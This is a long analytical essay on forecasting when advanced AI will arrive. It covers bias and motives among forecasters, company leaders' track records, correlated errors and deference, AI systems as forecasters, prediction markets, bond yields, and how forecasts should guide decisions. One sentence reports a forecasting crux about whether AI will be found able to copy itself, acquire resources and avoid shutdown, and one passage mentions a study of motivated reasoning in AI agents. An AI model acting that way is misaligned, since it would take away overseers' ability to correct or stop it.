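Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the opposite accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believes that Open Philanthropy and the people around it held timelines that were far too long, reached them by invalid reasoning, and promoted them at the expense of saner views. He compares them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking steamship who tells passengers heading for the lifeboats that, by his analysis, the ship has a 10% chance of sinking as early as next week.

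Yudkowsky asked insiders to correct him. One commenter, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that Open Philanthropy's view in about 2020 amounted to a median of roughly 30 years, but didn't think it had set out to promote that view. Another had helped build Tom Davidson's later model, which gave earlier dates. He said its basic argument existed by December 2021 and the report was nearly final before ChatGPT came out. So Open Philanthropy did not wait for public opinion to change before working on shorter timelines.

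A third commenter remembered a private talk in 2018, hosted by people close to Open Philanthropy. The hosts took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that publicity would persuade others to build AI without convincing them that it was dangerous. This is one person's memory of one event, but if it is accurate, some forecasts published in that period gave later dates than influential people privately thought possible, out of concern about safety rather than respectability.

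A commenter on Astral Codex Ten made a more specific version of the charge, suggesting that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less settled the result of Biological Anchors in advance. The commenter argued that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. As evidence, the commenter noted that Cotra later moved her date in the same direction as opinion around her, and said she had done so mostly after further thought and conversation, not because of events. Alexander replied that only one study of algorithmic progress had been available to her, so she had little freedom. The commenter answered that her later revision contained about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of them simply a higher figure for algorithms, so in 2020 she could have reached an earlier date in other ways.

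In the simple calculation for closing the gap to AGI, Cotra's low algorithm figure added nine years. A motive could explain at most four of them, the four that came from her own adjustment. The other five came from relying on a study of image recognition, which would have misled even a forecaster with no motive.

### What a motive can show

Knowing that someone has a motive makes their forecast weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the opposite more likely. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2030, and then a company leader predicts it. If the leader would make this prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the investor's probability should rise to:

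(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

If the leader would predict AGI whether or not it was coming, the probability should stay at 30%. It would fall only if the leader were more likely to predict AGI when it wasn't coming than when it was.

Guessing at motives can also mislead. One reader of Astral Codex Ten used to think forecasters leaned towards early dates because they wanted to live to see AGI, and now thinks the bias ran the other way. Another had often adjusted his trust in people's claims by guessing at their motives instead of looking at their track records. He found this easy to justify but "actively misleading".

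A motive justifies a prediction about the direction of forecasting errors. If a wish for importance or money drives the community's forecasts, they should overestimate the speed of AI progress on average, whereas a wish for respectability should lead to underestimates.

#### The direction of the errors

Since 2022, most of the community's scored forecasts of AI capabilities have underestimated the pace of progress. Revenue forecasts are an even better test of whether the community exaggerates, because a wish to impress investors should inflate them more than any others. The AI Digest's respondents predicted little more than half of what the AI companies earned.

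There are exceptions. The community expected the public to worry about AI sooner than it did. That error is consistent with wanting one's subject to matter, but spending all day on the subject could have the same effect. AI 2027 predicted faster progress overall in 2025 than occurred, and the AI Futures Project found that OpenAI's valuation was well below the scenario's prediction.

AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025. Motivated reasoning is a poor explanation for that mistake, because the economists METR asked about its programming trial also overestimated AI's effect, and they had no obvious stake in short timelines.

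An important weakness of the test is that AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 40 points. An unbiased forecaster expected 20, and another with the same evidence but a desire for fast progress expected 25. The second forecast is biased but still 15 points too low. The record therefore rules out a bias large enough to push forecasts above the actual results, but not a smaller one.

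Comparing groups that faced the same surprise helps only a little, because AI experts may have beaten superforecasters by having a bias that happened to match the outcome rather than by knowing more.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

The best-known study of bias in AI timelines, *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), predates the current boom. It examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from the 1950s, reduced each to a single year, and tested two popular theories about forecasters' motives.

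#### Always twenty years away

According to the first theory, people predict that AI will arrive in 15 to 25 years because that is close enough for their work to seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. They also reported that expert and non-expert predictions clustered in the same way, as did 15 predictions that had already failed.

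Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts was wrong because they had misread a column in their spreadsheet, as Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of, say, a model, so Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong then redid the analysis with better categories and found that 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

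The new figures fit the theory fairly well, since AGI researchers had the most to gain from a date that was near but safe. But each group was very small, and people who expected AGI within their careers had more reason to start working on it. "Twenty years" is also a natural answer for someone with only a vague idea.

Whatever causes this habit, the safety community doesn't have it today. Many members expect AGI so soon that, if they are wrong, they will find out well before they retire.

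#### Just in time to be saved

The second theory is that people predict that AI will arrive just before they die, because they hope it will save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces it to Pattie Maes of MIT, who had looked at public predictions of when humans would copy their minds into computers. The dates matched the years when the people making the predictions would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

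Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly across the 30 years on either side of that date, about 17% would have fallen that close.

AI Impacts also tested the theory by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. If the theory were true, a 30-year-old would expect AI in about 50 years and a 70-year-old in about ten, so the correlation would be strongly negative. It was −0.017, which is close to zero. This is good evidence against one kind of wishful thinking, but Maes's original observation was about mind copying, which may matter more than human-level AI to people who hope to escape death.

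#### Credit for speaking early

The same data contain clearer evidence of a wish for attention. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares people who volunteered predictions in public with similar people who answered surveys. The public predictions gave dates roughly a decade earlier. Some of that gap probably arose because people with exciting views are more likely to announce them.

Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, explain why even an honest scoring system can reward early dates. A question such as "Will AGI arrive by 2035?" can resolve "yes" on any day, but it can't resolve "no" until the end of 2035. Forecasters who would rather have their reward soon will therefore care more about the cases in which the event happens early. Let *p* be the probability they really believe, *e* the probability that the event happens early, and *r* the extra value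 they place on an early reward. Under the Brier score, their best answer is:

Stated probability = (p + e × r) ÷ (1 + e × r)

If forecasters believe the chance of a "yes" is 50%, including a 20% chance of an early "yes", and they value early rewards 1.5 times as much as later ones, they do best by reporting 55%.

Hoga and Lehmann tested whether the timing of rewards biases forecasts, using 202 forecasters on Metaculus, which awards points as soon as a question resolves. On questions with a fixed date, such as elections, the forecasters were very well calibrated. On questions that could resolve early only if the event happened, they gave about a 79% chance to events that happened 70% of the time. The difference remained after adjusting for topic and comparing each forecaster's own answers on the two kinds of question. Only about 3% of the forecasts concerned AI, and half looked less than four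 months ahead. Hoga and Lehmann expect a larger effect on long-range questions, where the rewards are further apart in time. They recommend asking whether something will have happened by a fixed date and awarding no points until then.

### The record of company leaders

The leaders of AI companies have the most money at stake, and they are the one group whose errors mostly ran in the direction that the hype charge predicts, though Todd found those errors small. Some of the best-known predictions by leaders and former leaders are these:

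| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Eric Schmidt (formerly Google), 2025: world-class AI mathematicians within a year | Roughly right |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), October 2025: an AI research intern "plausible" by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
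| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| Musk, August 2026: AI superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027 | Open |

Musk's dates have slipped the most. Marcus (2026) argues in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that Musk has essentially moved the same prediction from 2025 to 2027. The predicted date was 20 months away in April 2024 and 16 months away in August 2026, so it had come only four months closer in 28 months. Marcus offered to bet a million dollars against each prediction and got no answer. Musk's silence is weak evidence about what he believes, since a million dollars means almost nothing to him.

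Amodei's prediction about code was wrong mainly about timing. In *2025 in AI predictions*, jessicata judged it false "in the relevant sense" at its September 2025 deadline, but by late 2026 AI was writing almost all the code at some software companies. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* makes a more serious complaint, that Amodei said something like AGI was two to three years away and was still saying so 20 months later.

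Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reported OpenAI's announcement that September that it had met the goal on the schedule Altman predicted. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. "Plausible" is a cautious word, and OpenAI judged its own success.

Schmidt's prediction about mathematics is the best example of why forecasts shouldn't be judged by motive. A reader who dismissed every optimistic prediction from the industry would have been right about Musk but badly wrong about Schmidt. Marcus, who was right to doubt Musk in 2024, called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy", but Todd now counts Schmidt among the few people who foresaw what happened.

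These examples come from people who make headlines, so they make the industry look more optimistic than it is. jessicata found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI, but noted that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect striking progress.

#### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 matters most, because the company made it officially and defined powerful AI as matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most fields and working alone for days or weeks. In late 2025, Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at about 6%. It proposed counting the prediction as false if AI clearly can't automate AI research, or most remote office work, by the start of July 2027. A safety organisation publicly told an AI company that its date was too early, which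 is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole field benefits from hype.

Redwood Research also estimated that if Anthropic's forecast were right, AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take a person one day by March 2026, and tasks that take two weeks by June. Redwood suggested halving METR's time horizons to compare them with a company's own engineering. This reduces METR's November figure of about 40 hours to 20 hours, or two and a half working days, which puts AI about seven months behind the pace Anthropic's forecast implied.

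AI was ahead of the same schedule on another measure, the speed of research engineers, which AI was supposed to increase fivefold by September 2026. Anthropic's staff and Cotra informally estimated the gain in research labour at twice that or more. Redwood Research had expected engineers to be only about twice as fast by early 2027. If those estimates are even roughly right, Anthropic, which has a financial interest in fast progress, came closer on this point than the sceptical safety researchers did.

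### Choosing the questions and the evidence

Signed error can reveal bias in how people answer forecasting questions, but not in which questions they choose, and motives may influence the choice more than the answers. Someone who wants AGI to be near can track time horizons on METR's tests, while someone who wants it to be distant can track success on messy office work. If both forecast their chosen measure perfectly, their signed error will be zero even though each picked the measure that suits their hopes.

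Motives can also affect when people stop looking for evidence. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tests for this in AI agents by framing the same task in different ways, only some of which fit what the agent already tends to believe. An agent may reasonably give more weight to a conclusion that fits its earlier beliefs, but if it searches the data differently depending on the framing, it is probably engaged in motivated reasoning.

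A similar experiment with safety researchers would be easy to design. The organisers could give everyone the same mixed results on AI progress, randomise whether the first few pointed to early or late AGI, and record how much more each person read before giving a date. If people with short timelines kept reading mainly when the first results pointed to late AGI, they would be making Ben's mistake, even if their benchmark forecasts had always been accurate.

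## Shared sources, deference and checks from outside

An honest forecaster can still be wrong for the same reason as everyone they trust. Nine in ten of the AI Digest's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached their dates separately than if they took them from the same few sources.

### Counting independent opinions

Averaging many forecasts helps because individual errors partly cancel. If 100 people each have a typical error of five years and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of only half a year. Errors that people share don't cancel, however many people one asks. Statisticians describe the sharing with r, the average correlation between two forecasters' errors, and use it to work out how many unrelated forecasters would be as informative as the actual group:

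Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If 100 forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 100 ÷ 30.7, or about three, independent forecasters. The average of all 100 forecasts has a typical error of about 2.8 years, instead of the half a year it would have if the errors were uncorrelated.

| Forecasters | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
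| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, so surveying more of the same people soon adds very little. If r is 0.3, going from 100 forecasters to 200 adds the equivalent of 0.04 independent opinions. A single outsider who is equally accurate, and whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's, adds one. If that outsider's typical error were twice as large, they would still add a quarter of an opinion, about six times as much as the extra hundred insiders.

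Nobody can measure r for AGI dates until the question resolves, because the errors aren't known yet. Nobody can infer it from the spread of the answers either. If a hundred people all use the same growth rate for effective compute and the rate is too low, their dates may be close together and all decades late. Scored forecasts suggest that the shared error can be large, since language models after 2022 surprised nearly everyone in the same direction.

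#### Where the shared errors come from

Much of what forecasters share is data. METR's time horizons appear in Cotra's and Todd's forecasts, the expert panel's questions and the AI Futures Model. When METR corrected its figure for Claude Opus 4.6, it changed a starting point that all these forecasters might have used. A flaw that METR hadn't noticed would have misled them all.

Forecasters also build on each other's models. Davidson's 2023 model extended Cotra's, and Crox then put new measurements into Davidson's. Each version corrected something, but all three rest on the assumption that progress depends mainly on effective compute. If that assumption is wrong, the later versions are wrong too, even with perfect measurements.

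Someone without time to study timelines may defer to a well-known forecaster such as Kokotajlo and adopt his median, and a friend may then adopt it from them. A survey of all three would count their forecasts as separate answers.

The forecasts from November 2026 are an unusually clear example of forecasters sharing sources. METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on the new forecasts by the AI Futures Project's six authors, and Davidson and Cotra relied on it too. Lifland and colleagues also used a simple model of Davidson's as one of their methods.

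A reader could count eight forecasters there, but if their errors about the speed-up have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent opinions. All eight may have been right to react to METR's report, since good evidence ought to move everyone who sees it. But a reader who had already taken the report into account should have changed their own forecast very little on learning that the eight had found it convincing.

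### When to borrow a forecast

Deference is often the most accurate choice for the person deferring. Suppose a student's own estimate would typically be wrong by nine years and an expert's by three. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination weights each estimate by one over the square of its typical error, which gives the expert 90% of the weight. The combined estimate has a typical error of 2.8 years, so including the student's months of work improves on copying the expert by about two months.

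Deferring to an expert requires knowing who the expert is. Weather forecasters and surgeons have long track records to compare, but nobody has such a record for predicting when AGI will arrive, and confidence or fame is a poor substitute. The case for deference is stronger on narrower questions. For example, someone who wants to know whether a benchmark's scoring is reliable has good reason to ask the person who built it.

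The other danger is counting the same opinion more than once because it has influenced other people's forecasts. Suppose Priya concludes from the evidence that AGI will arrive in 2030. Leo's own reading suggests 2040, but he respects Priya, so he averages their dates and says 2035. Mei would also say 2040 on her own, but she averages her date with the two she has heard and says 2035. A newcomer who asks all three gets an average of about 2033, although their separate conclusions average about 2037. Priya's research makes up two-thirds of the newcomer's answer instead of one-third, even though nobody has done anything foolish.

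The newcomer could undo the damage if each person gave two dates. One is an independent impression, which is the date the person would give from their own examination of the evidence, ignoring other people's conclusions. The other is an all-things-considered view, which also accounts for other people's opinions and how reliable they are. Leo would report an independent impression of 2040, which a survey should collect, and an all-things-considered view of 2035, which he should use to plan his career.

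Few published timelines make this separation. Lifland and colleagues do something related by publishing both their models' predictions and their all-things-considered views. Readers can see how far the authors depart from their models, but not how much they have influenced each other. The authors can't easily tell either, because people who work together for years absorb each other's assumptions, and nobody who has read AI 2027 can report the impression they would have had without it.

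But even an approximate answer would be useful. Forecasters can at least say whether they estimated the growth rate themselves or took it from someone else, as the AI Futures Project did when it named METR's report. Readers can then treat forecasts with the same source as one forecast.

### Whether argument between camps removes error

People outside a community might find its shared mistakes by arguing with its members. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

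The Institute recruited 22 people, 11 of them worried about AI and 11 sceptical. The worried group were domain experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They read background material, discussed it, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The cruxes had to resolve by 2030.

By the end, the worried group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group had moved substantially towards the other. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to a top crux like this to close the roughly 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

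Both camps gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly every economically relevant field by 2100. They also came much closer to agreeing about very long-term harm. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, of extinction or another severe decline in human numbers or well-being within 1,000 years. They disagreed mostly about how quickly such AI would become dangerous and how much evidence an extraordinary claim requires.

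The project therefore did little to remove error, since a gap between 20% and 0.12% means that at least one group was badly wrong. It did make it less likely that the groups disagreed only because they hadn't heard each other's best arguments. The project had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the result may not apply to people with milder views. Arguments about a particular input may do more to improve timeline forecasts. For example, better measurements could have corrected the growth rate in Biological Anchors without anyone changing their general outlook.

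### AI systems as outside forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts, and they have no career in AI safety to protect. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still led AI models on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting ability. They mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver had predicted AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen in one to two. About nine months later, in July 2026, the institute reported that AI had likely caught up, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

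Metaculus has run a series of contests between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the best ten bots. These are the bots' scores, where 0 means that the teams did equally well and a negative number means that the professionals won:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
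| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6 to 6 |

Metaculus published the intervals up to spring 2026. The last interval follows from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson (2026) gives for the summer difference in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The summer result is compatible with a modest advantage for either the bots or the professionals, but not with an advantage as large as the professionals had in 2025. Anyone extrapolating from the first four contests would have expected the bots to fall further behind.

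Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Combining more bots made the result worse. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, probably because many of the bots were weak, and many may have run on the same few underlying models.

#### Copying the crowd

Some of the AI systems' success may come from forecasts they were given. ForecastBench includes questions from prediction platforms and shows AI systems the platform's current price, which is already a forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It also objects that the superforecasters' results date from 2024, and that one could answer many of the "market questions" from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells human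 forecasts, so it has a reason to find fault, but anyone can check these points.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, tested how much information forecasters added to the market price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. An AI system called Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest. The calculation allowed for the number of tests, because about 26 of the 527 would appear significant at the usual 5% level by luck.

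This objection applies to people as well as machines. It matters most to someone collecting independent opinions, because if they consult a prediction market and then an AI system that has copied the market, they have consulted one source twice.

Copying can't explain everything AI forecasters do, though. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes an AI agent reading election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents, and estimates that such systems can do a week of his research in half an hour. He is a forecaster who works with the company that built the agent. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he changed his mind. He still sees their tournament successes as more like exhibition results than wins in strict head-to-head contests, and he has seen agents make errors in probability and rely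 too heavily on their own reasoning.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that several superforecasters who predicted an early win for AI also thought it would mean little in practice because of the benchmark's design. Another expected the last improvements to be "brutally hard" for AI. That forecaster seems to have been too pessimistic about AI's progress on the benchmark, but its robustness across unfamiliar questions remains largely untested.

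#### Questions the tournaments leave out

Safety researchers often want a conditional forecast, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments pause AI development. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, and were working on a better test.

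Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead someone who wants to know what a policy would do. In this invented example, AI has an even chance of turning out to be alarming or reassuring, and a pause halves the risk of catastrophe in both cases:

| How AI turns out | Chance of a pause | Risk with a pause | Risk without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| Reassuring | 10% | 1% | 2% |

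The overall risk is 9% if governments pause and about 5% if they don't, because they mostly pause when AI is alarming. Someone who read the difference as the effect of a pause would conclude that pausing is dangerous. To estimate that effect, a forecaster has to compare worlds that differ only in whether governments pause.

Nobody can rerun history to check such an estimate, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, then repeat this many times. A game is far simpler than politics, but it may show whether AI systems can tell a cause from a warning sign.

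Today's AI forecasters are too new to have a track record on long-range questions, such as those about 2035. A system that forecasts well over three months may do so because it reads news quickly, which would help little over ten years.

AI systems also seem to share people's difficulty in forecasting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and that it solved one within months. These systems learn from human writing and use the same charts as the safety community, so their errors are probably related to the community's. They may be a good check on forecasts about legislation or company revenue, but a much weaker one on forecasts about AI capabilities.

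### Prediction platforms

Prediction markets let people buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays a dollar and costs 70 cents implies roughly a 70% chance. Metaculus instead combines its users' stated probabilities. These platforms bring in people from well outside the safety community, some of whom lose money when they are wrong.

The largest test of forecasting platforms' accuracy, by a team led by Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University, appeared in PNAS in October 2026, after first circulating as *The knowability of the future*. The team studied about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, on 12 subjects and over periods from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes the main finding, that the forecasts were highly calibrated overall.

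*Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), from the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il, reports that users' forecasts overestimated the chance of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chance of events involving elections. Opposite errors like these can cancel out in an average. If technology events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time, and an equal number of election events given a 70% chance happen 80% of the time, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated when the two groups are combined.

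A platform could therefore be well calibrated overall and still do poorly on the few questions that matter to a safety researcher. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a separate study of Kalshi and Polymarket, finds that sports dominated trading on Kalshi, with 43.2 million trades. It classifies 42.5% of Polymarket's markets as "other", which includes technology launches, celebrity events and internet jokes.

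Platforms overestimate technology, but most recent errors about AI capabilities came from predicting progress that was too slow. Anyone who had lowered their forecasts of AI capabilities for 2026 to correct for the platforms' bias would have made them worse. The difference may come from the questions. Many technology questions probably ask whether a company will release a product by some date, and companies are often late, while a benchmark question asks how good the best system will be. Hoga and Lehmann's finding that people overstate the chance of events that could resolve early may also explain part of the platforms' bias.

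Gilead's team found that forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract. Later forecasts were more accurate mainly because people became better at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. This is encouraging about forecasts made well before a deadline, but in a three-month contract, the quarter mark is only about two months before the answer is known.

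Prediction market prices are harder to interpret for distant events because traders have to wait for their money. If they could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract with a 50% chance of paying a dollar in ten years is worth only about 31 cents today, and a reader might mistake that price for a 31% chance. A platform can reduce this problem by paying interest, but it can't do much about a contract on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

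### Interest rates as a forecast of advanced AI

Bond investors have far more money at stake than anyone on a prediction platform, and they already make bets that last 30 years. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that these bets contain a forecast of advanced AI. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect the available information.)

Their argument starts with how people decide to save. If they expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save now. If they expect AI to kill everyone, they have less reason still. Either way they save less and want to borrow more, which raises real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. A standard formula from economics is:

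Real interest rate ≈ ρ + θ × growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here ρ measures how impatient people are, growth is the expected growth of their spending, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that long-term real interest rates were low in early 2023. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within about 30 years, and that anyone sure investors were wrong could bet against long-term bonds.

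The argument works well against the claim that investors confidently expect such AI. It says much less about whether they think it has, for instance, a one-in-five chance. To see why, set ρ at 1% and θ at 1, and let spending normally grow by 2% a year. Then let investors give some probability to a boom in which growth jumps to 30% a year after 20 years:

| Probability of the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
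|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The rate rises slowly at first because a bond is most valuable in futures where its owner isn't rich, and investors who think a boom is unlikely still want to prepare for those futures. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years also adds only about a third of a percentage point. Ordinary changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy can move rates by that much, so a fairly low rate is compatible with a substantial chance of transformative AI.

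The benefits of AI may also go to a small number of people. Someone who expects AI to take their job has a reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that long-term bond yields fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard model, this means investors came to expect slower growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely. It could also mean that some investors became worried about their incomes, which the model can't represent because it has only one typical consumer.

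An investor who knew better might not correct the price either. A bet against long-term bonds makes money only when interest rates rise, which may not happen until other investors change their minds. The bet can lose money for years before then, and an investor who expects extinction may have little time to enjoy the profit. Many investors may never have considered how AI would affect a 30-year bond.

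Interest rates are a useful check because most of the people who set them don't read AI timelines or know anyone who writes them. If long-term real rates rose to 8% without a debt crisis or some other obvious cause, that would be strong evidence that investors had come to expect something extraordinary. Rates near 3% are evidence against the view that informed investors are nearly certain of AGI, but they give almost no reason to lower an estimate of the chance of AGI from 20% to 10%.

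## How much a decision should depend on the forecast

Even an excellent forecast doesn't help someone who would make the same choice without it. How often that happens depends on the options and what each is worth.

### Which errors change a choice

Suppose a researcher is choosing between two projects. The quick one is a detailed plan for reducing risk with techniques that already exist. The slow one is to build up a community of AI safety researchers in China, which would take many years. The researcher estimates what each would be worth, in arbitrary units of impact:

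| | Advanced AI within five years | Advanced AI later |
|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 10 | 4 |
| Slow project | 1 | 12 |

If p is the probability that advanced AI arrives within five years, the expected values are:

Quick project = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

Slow project = p + 12(1 − p) = 12 − 11p

The two are equal when p is 8/17, or about 47%. The quick project is better above that, and the slow one is better below it.

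| Probability of "within five years" | Quick project | Slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8 | 8.7 |
| 47% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 |

Two forecasters at 60% and 90% would disagree strongly about timelines, but both would choose the quick project. If the evidence best supports 90%, the forecaster at 60% loses nothing by being 30 points too low. If it best supports 40%, the same forecaster still chooses the quick project, which is now worth 6.4 units, while the slow project is worth 7.6. The forecaster therefore loses 1.2 units, even though the error is only 20 points.

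An error causes a loss only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of 47%. The loss is then 17 times the distance between the correct probability and 47%, so someone who says 60% when the evidence supports 45% loses only about a third of a unit.

The same calculation shows when more research on timelines is worthwhile. Suppose the researcher's current forecast is 45%, and a month of study would move it to either 30% or 60%, with equal probability. Without the study, the researcher would choose the slow project, worth 7.05 units. Choosing the better project after the study would be worth 8.15 units on average, so the study is worthwhile if spending the month on it loses less than 1.1 units. But if the forecast is 75% and the study would move it to 60% or 90%, the researcher will choose the quick project either way, so the study is worth nothing.

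The payoffs are guesses too. If the slow project were worth 8 after a late arrival instead of 12, the threshold would fall to 31%, and if it were worth 20, the threshold would rise to 64%. Someone whose forecast is 50% may therefore learn more by asking people in China how such a project would go than by reading another timelines model.

### Dividing a budget

A funder can support both projects, and the first grant in an area usually does more good than the tenth. Suppose the value of each project grows with the square root of the money it receives, so four times the money produces twice the value. If Q and S are the expected values of the quick and slow projects in the table above, the best division is:

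Share for the quick project = Q² ÷ (Q² + S²)

| Probability of "within five years" | Share for the quick project |
|---|---|
| 30% | 31% |
| 47% | 50% |
| 60% | 66% |
| 90% | 95% |

People who forecast 60% and 90% no longer make the same decision, and every forecasting error now loses some value. But moderate errors lose little, because the whole decision no longer flips at a single point. A funder who acts on 60% when the evidence supports 40% loses about 3% of the achievable value, compared with 16% for the researcher with a single project. A funder who confuses 60% with 90% loses about 8%.

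People who care about the whole field's results should also look at what everyone else is doing. Suppose a researcher puts the probability at 60%, so about 66% of the field's effort should go to quick work, but 80% already does. The next person will then add more by doing slow work, even though the researcher's forecast favours the quick project. So people can't always choose a career based on a timeline alone.

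### The costs of being early and late

Some decisions are about when to be ready, such as the date by which a government should be able to test dangerous models. If each year of being early has a fixed cost and each year of being late has another, the best target date is the one that satisfies:

Probability that AI arrives before the target date = yearly cost of being early ÷ (yearly cost of being early + yearly cost of being late)

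If being late is nine times as bad as being early by the same amount, the target should be the date by which there is a 10% chance that AI has arrived. The median is the right target only when the two are equally bad.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast a 10% chance that AI would arrive by sometime in 2027, with a median of 2030. Someone for whom being ready too late was nine times as bad as being ready too early should have prepared for 2027, even though Kokotajlo thought AI would probably arrive later. If being ready too early was nine times as bad instead, they should have aimed for a date after 2050. In both cases, the spread of the forecast matters more than its median.

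The difficulty is estimating how harmful it would be to act too late or too early. Sarma and colleagues explain why people may overestimate the harm of being late. If a government fails to prepare and something goes wrong, the damage is obvious and so is who was responsible. The harms of acting too early are spread out and harder to notice. Compliance rules may favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument from unequal harms, taken to extremes, can justify almost any amount of precaution. If being late is three times as harmful as being early, rather than nine times, the target in the formula moves from the 10% date to the 25% date, which may be years later if the distribution is wide.

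### Whether short timelines deserve extra weight

Many people in the safety community give more weight to short timelines than their probability alone would justify. They argue that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have had time to work on the problem than if it comes late, so each person matters more. They also argue that the danger of AI taking control is greater if it comes soon, so there is more risk to remove.

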